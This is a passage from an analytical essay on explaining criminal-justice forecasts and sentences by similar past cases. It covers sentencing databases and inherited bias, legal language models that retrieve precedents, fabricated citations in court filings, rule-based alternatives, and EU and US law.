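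Participants rated forecasts as less fair when the defendant's race had changed them, and as fairer when they came from the adjusted version. They also rated forecasts explained by matching defendants as less fair than those explained by factor weights (p = 0.06) or by the rates for each factor (p = 0.08). Neither difference reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, and both appeared only after the researchers controlled for participants' existing views on race and machine learning. This evidence is weak by itself, but it agrees with the second experiment by Binns and colleagues.

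A low fairness rating doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is bad. Participants seemed better at separating the forecasts that depended on race from the others when they saw matching defendants than when they saw factor weights (p = 0.07). Dodge and colleagues had expected this, because in a borderline case only about half of the matching defendants have the predicted outcome, so the reader can see how weak the support for the forecast is. One participant objected that the program had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom "only a little over 50% reoffended". That is a good reason to distrust the forecast, and a list of factor weights would not have shown it.

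In a November 2026 experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, non-experts made parole decisions with and without help from AI, and explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. The experiment measured the decisions themselves, which is different from asking people to rate fairness. Its explanations did not consist of past cases, so whether showing similar defendants would have the same effect remains an open question.

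### When matching defendants contradict the forecast

In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the defendants with identical features had the outcome that the program predicted. In 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%. These two groups can overlap, since a share of 47% would fall in both, so between 24% and 40% of the test cases had at least one of these problems.

Such conflicts can easily arise. Logistic regression gives each feature the same weight for everyone, so it can be wrong about people with an unusual combination of features. Small groups can also differ from the overall pattern by chance. If 55% of all people with a certain record reoffend, the best available guess for each of them is that they will reoffend. But in about one in four random samples of 22 such people, fewer than half will have reoffended.

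Suppose a program forecasts that a burglar will reoffend, but only eight of 20 matching defendants did. An honest explanation should give both numbers, state that these cases do not support the forecast, and then show which factors produced it.

When the outcomes of matching past cases are split almost evenly, the explanation should make clear that the records don't settle the matter. If 12 of 22 matching defendants faced new charges, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 73%, a range that "55%" alone leaves out. The explanation should also use "faced new charges" rather than "reoffended", since the data don't include crimes that the police never discovered.

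### Databases of past sentences

Sentencing information systems show judges what sentences other courts have passed. *Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data Analysis* (Gormley et al., 2022) describes the one in New South Wales, the main part of an online database run by the state's Judicial Commission. It serves judges, courts, lawyers and government agencies. Others can apply for access, but the subscription fee is substantial. Scotland and Ireland later developed their own systems.

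The Scottish system began in the 1990s as a prototype for the High Court, and its designers recognised that its future depended on how judges received it. It had to overcome a tradition, described by the sentencing scholar Tata, of treating every case as unique and avoiding any public position on "going rates". To measure the effect of such a system, researchers would have to compare the sentences of judges who consulted it with those of similar judges who did not, since knowing who may use it reveals little about its effect.

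China went further in 2020, when its Supreme People's Court required judges to search for similar cases in some situations, such as when no clear rule covers the dispute or when the case is going to their court's adjudication committee, a panel of senior judges. If judges find a relevant "guiding case" issued by the Supreme People's Court, they must refer to it, while most other rulings serve only as references.

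Statistics on past sentences can be a poor guide even when accurate. According to Gormley and colleagues, the Crown Court in England and Wales in 2011 gave an average of 50 months to offenders convicted after a trial and 22 months to those who pleaded guilty. Part of this 56% difference may arise because people who go to trial have committed more serious crimes or face more charges. A judge who took the averages as a precedent would give far too large a discount for a guilty plea.

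From 2011 to 2015, the Crown Court Sentencing Survey asked judges to record the factors behind each sentence, including some that court files omit, such as remorse or caring for a relative. Researchers who used these data found that discounts for guilty pleas were smaller and generally in line with the official guideline. They also found that judges disregarded many previous convictions as too old, too trivial or unrelated to the new crime. A program that matches burglars by their total number of previous convictions may therefore pair people whom a judge would consider different.

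Better records take more of judges' time. In its last year, the survey covered only 60% of Crown Court sentences, and it never covered the magistrates' courts, which hand down more than 90% of all sentences. The Sentencing Council replaced it with occasional data collections, partly to reduce the burden on judges.

Scotland's High Court has been wary of basing sentencing guidance on limited statistics. Scottish Legal News' *High Court refuses Crown motion for guideline judgment on rape sentencing* reports that prosecutors offered a table of average sentences and comparisons with England and Wales, Ireland and New Zealand. Lady Dorrian, who gave the court's opinion, called the statistical evidence "sparse". A judge could learn little about a particular rape case from the average sentence for all rapes.

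### Past practice as a norm

A database describes what courts have done, but judges may come to treat the usual sentence as the right one. In an invented example, courts have given an average of 18 months for an offence over ten years, with the same number of sentences every year. Judges now believe that 12 months is right, but each chooses a sentence halfway between 12 months and the average in the database. If the database shows only the previous year's sentences, the average new sentence falls to 12.75 months by the third year. If it pools all the years, the average new sentence in the third year is still about 14.7 months, because the pool includes old sentences that no judge still agrees with.

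The same mechanism can perpetuate past discrimination. Suppose courts used to give white offenders 12 months and black offenders 15 months for the same crime. How much of this difference persists depends on how the database selects similar cases. If it matches on race, or on a close stand-in such as postcode, judges will see 15 months as normal for a black offender. If it matches only on the crime and the criminal record, and the two groups are equally large, everyone's comparison cases will average 13.5 months. Following that average removes the difference, but gives everyone a longer sentence than white offenders used to receive.

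Under a strict theory of precedent, a single discriminatory sentence can raise later sentences. If a court gave a black offender two years for a minor burglary, and a less serious case sets a minimum for more serious ones, everyone who committed a more serious burglary would have to receive at least two years. Leaving race out of the comparison would not prevent this, since the unfair minimum would then apply to offenders of every race.

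Defenders of comparison can reply that discrimination existed before the databases, and that comparison makes it visible. Some evidence supports this. The Sentencing Council added offenders' ethnicity to its survey data and used the combined data to study sentences for drug offences. In its guidelines, the Council now tells judges about evidence that, for drug and firearms offences, courts give immediate prison sentences to a higher proportion of Black offenders and those of "Other" ethnicity than of White and Asian offenders. A judge could not have discovered this pattern from a few memorable cases.

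However, the reply supports analysing the whole database, not showing a judge five similar cases. Those five might all look reasonable even if courts as a whole treated one group more harshly. The analysis also has to allow for legitimate differences between groups, because uncorrected figures can overstate or understate unfair treatment. Deciding which differences to adjust for is hard. If the police stop black people more often, black people's longer criminal records may partly reflect those stops, and adjusting for the records could hide some of the unfairness.

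Keeping the comparisons secret is hardly safer. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe an opaque program that the Dutch tax authorities used to find fraud in childcare benefits. The program was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, a pattern that a family could not have detected from its own file alone. The authorities demanded money back from families who had done nothing wrong.

### Language models that retrieve precedents

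Retrieval-augmented language models can use past judgments to predict or justify a new one. The model typically compares the retrieved cases with the new case and proposes a charge or a sentence. In a 2023 system called precedent-enhanced judgment prediction, a smaller model trained on legal data first narrows the possible outcomes. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) uses retrieval to predict sentence length.

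Accuracy has improved quickly. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that GPT-2, a 2019 model, was merely better than chance at simulating US Supreme Court rulings. The benchmark *JusticeAxis* (October 2026) compares recent models on four parts of a judgment, including the sentence.

| System | Correct, average of four parts | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% | 74% |
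| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 71% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 18% |

Legal search doubled the share of criminal sentences that Qwen3.8-27B got right. The benchmark also checks whether each answer is closest to the sound judgment, to a rigid application of the rules, or to discretion without a legal basis. With search, the share of answers without a legal basis fell from 30% to under 2%, while the share of rigid answers changed little, from 15% to 18%. It is unclear how much past cases contributed to these large benefits, because a legal search can also find statutes.

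A model can also do well because it has already seen the answers. In tests on Taiwanese law, *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that nearly all models failed to predict sentences accurately on at least one measure. Two small models did notably well but did poorly on other legal questions. The researchers infer that they had memorised judgments from their training data. If so, their success is little evidence of how they would do on new cases.

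Even a perfect forecast of a court's decision would not justify that decision. Santosh and colleagues object that many modern systems predict legal conclusions without any explicit legal reasoning, and often predict only whether one party won. Suppose a model predicts five years for the burglar because most similar burglars got five years. That pattern gives his lawyer no legal reasoning to challenge on appeal. The lawyer needs to know which facts mattered in law and which authority makes them matter. The argument-based programs described earlier at least give reasons that a lawyer could challenge.

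### Precedents that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent past cases, including their names and citations. They also misquote real cases or cite them for something the court never held. Searching a legal database reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with built-in retrieval gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better.

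The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate UK tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

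The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very large. But the database can only include errors that somebody noticed. Anyone with access to legal records can look up whether a case exists, but finding out that a real case has been misdescribed means reading it. The decline is therefore better evidence that invented cases are becoming rarer than that misdescribed ones are.

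Prosecutors and judges have also relied on faulty citations. Justice Land's opinion in *Payne v. State* (2026) concerns Hannah Payne, who asked for a new trial after a Georgia court sentenced her to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. The prosecutor used AI to draft the briefs opposing her request and a proposed order rejecting it, and did not check the citations. The trial judge issued an order, taken largely from the prosecutor's draft, with nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor then cited more unsuitable cases in the appeal.

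A program invented precedents that a prosecutor passed on to a judge, and neither of them looked the cases up. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, vacated the trial court's order, and told that court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. The conviction stood in the meantime because the Supreme Court had not yet considered the merits of the appeal.

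In October 2026 the English High Court considered a decision to continue prosecuting a boy for a rape he allegedly committed at age 11. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor's written reasons referred three times to a 2024 case that did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant a real 2009 decision. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) relays the Guardian's understanding that the false citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

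The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but let the prosecution continue because they decided that the legal principles she had relied on were not wrong. This is defensible, because a correct statement of the law is still correct when someone cites an invented case for it. But the citation gave her argument no support as a precedent, and the boy's lawyers had to spend time finding that out.

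Software could catch many of these errors by checking that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. Someone still has to read the case to confirm that it supports the argument and that its facts are close enough, and to check that no later court has overruled it.

### The case for enacted rules

A system can justify decisions by legislation instead of past cases. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, built a program that advises police and similar agencies on whether they may share or process personal data. They rely on legislation because it sets one framework for every institution, while case law can differ between institutions. Their second reason is that legislation uses precise language and defines its terms, whereas a line of cases generally has no single authoritative wording. The program also does not need a large database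 of past decisions.

The user fills in a form, and the program converts it into simple statements, such as that Alice is a police officer and Bob is under investigation. Some rules determine whether an article of the law applies, others determine whether the situation complies with it, and a third kind handles exceptions. If the rules give a consistent answer, the program reports that the action is required, prohibited, permitted or optional, and cites the legal source. If no rule gives an answer, it prompts the user for the missing facts most likely to produce one. If the rules contradict each other, it refers the conflict to an expert.

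In criminal justice, justifying a decision by a rule has clear advantages over justifying it by similar cases. An offender can read the rule, check whether it applies and point to a missing exception. The justification also doesn't depend on how courts treated other people, so it doesn't carry over the courts' past discrimination, although a legislature can write a discriminatory rule.

But legislation leaves many questions open. Santosh and colleagues point out that statutes contain vague terms, whose meaning courts often settle in landmark cases. A law may also set a maximum sentence for burglary without specifying the sentence for a particular burglar. The judge then has to use discretion, guidelines or comparisons with other offenders, which is much harder than what a program does when it applies rules to data sharing.

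Citing statutes doesn't prevent fabrication either if a language model supplies them. In *TW-LegalBench*, the most accurate model cited the right statutes only about 10% of the time, and the model that invented the fewest still had a 10% rate of citing statutes that did not exist. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues avoid this by having people link each rule to its source in advance, though those people could still encode a rule wrongly.

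Legislators can decide which factors a court may consider and how certain it must be, but judging whether a particular burglar is likely to commit another crime still requires evidence.

### What the law requires in Europe and the US

In the EU, the Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs most personal data that police and prosecutors use to deal with crime. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone and requires at least a right to human intervention. It also bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Its right of access lacks the GDPR's explicit reference to the "logic involved", but its preamble mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

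The EU's AI Act bans predictions that someone will commit a crime when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, the Act treats AI used in the legal context as high-risk. Developers of such systems must use relevant and representative data and design the systems so that the people in charge can understand and interpret the results.

Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but Prajescu and Confalonieri say this article applies from a year later. Telling a defendant that eight of 20 similar defendants reoffended would probably not be enough, because it leaves out how the forecast affected the sentence. A list of precedents would have the same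 defect if the judge had decided on other grounds.

The US has no general equivalent. Federal judges must state their reasons for a sentence in open court, but this duty doesn't require them to explain how a risk score works. The best-known ruling on such scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant objected that he could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk because its developer kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider the score but may not let it determine the sentence, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required written warnings to accompany the score, including one that COMPAS relies on group data and so can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
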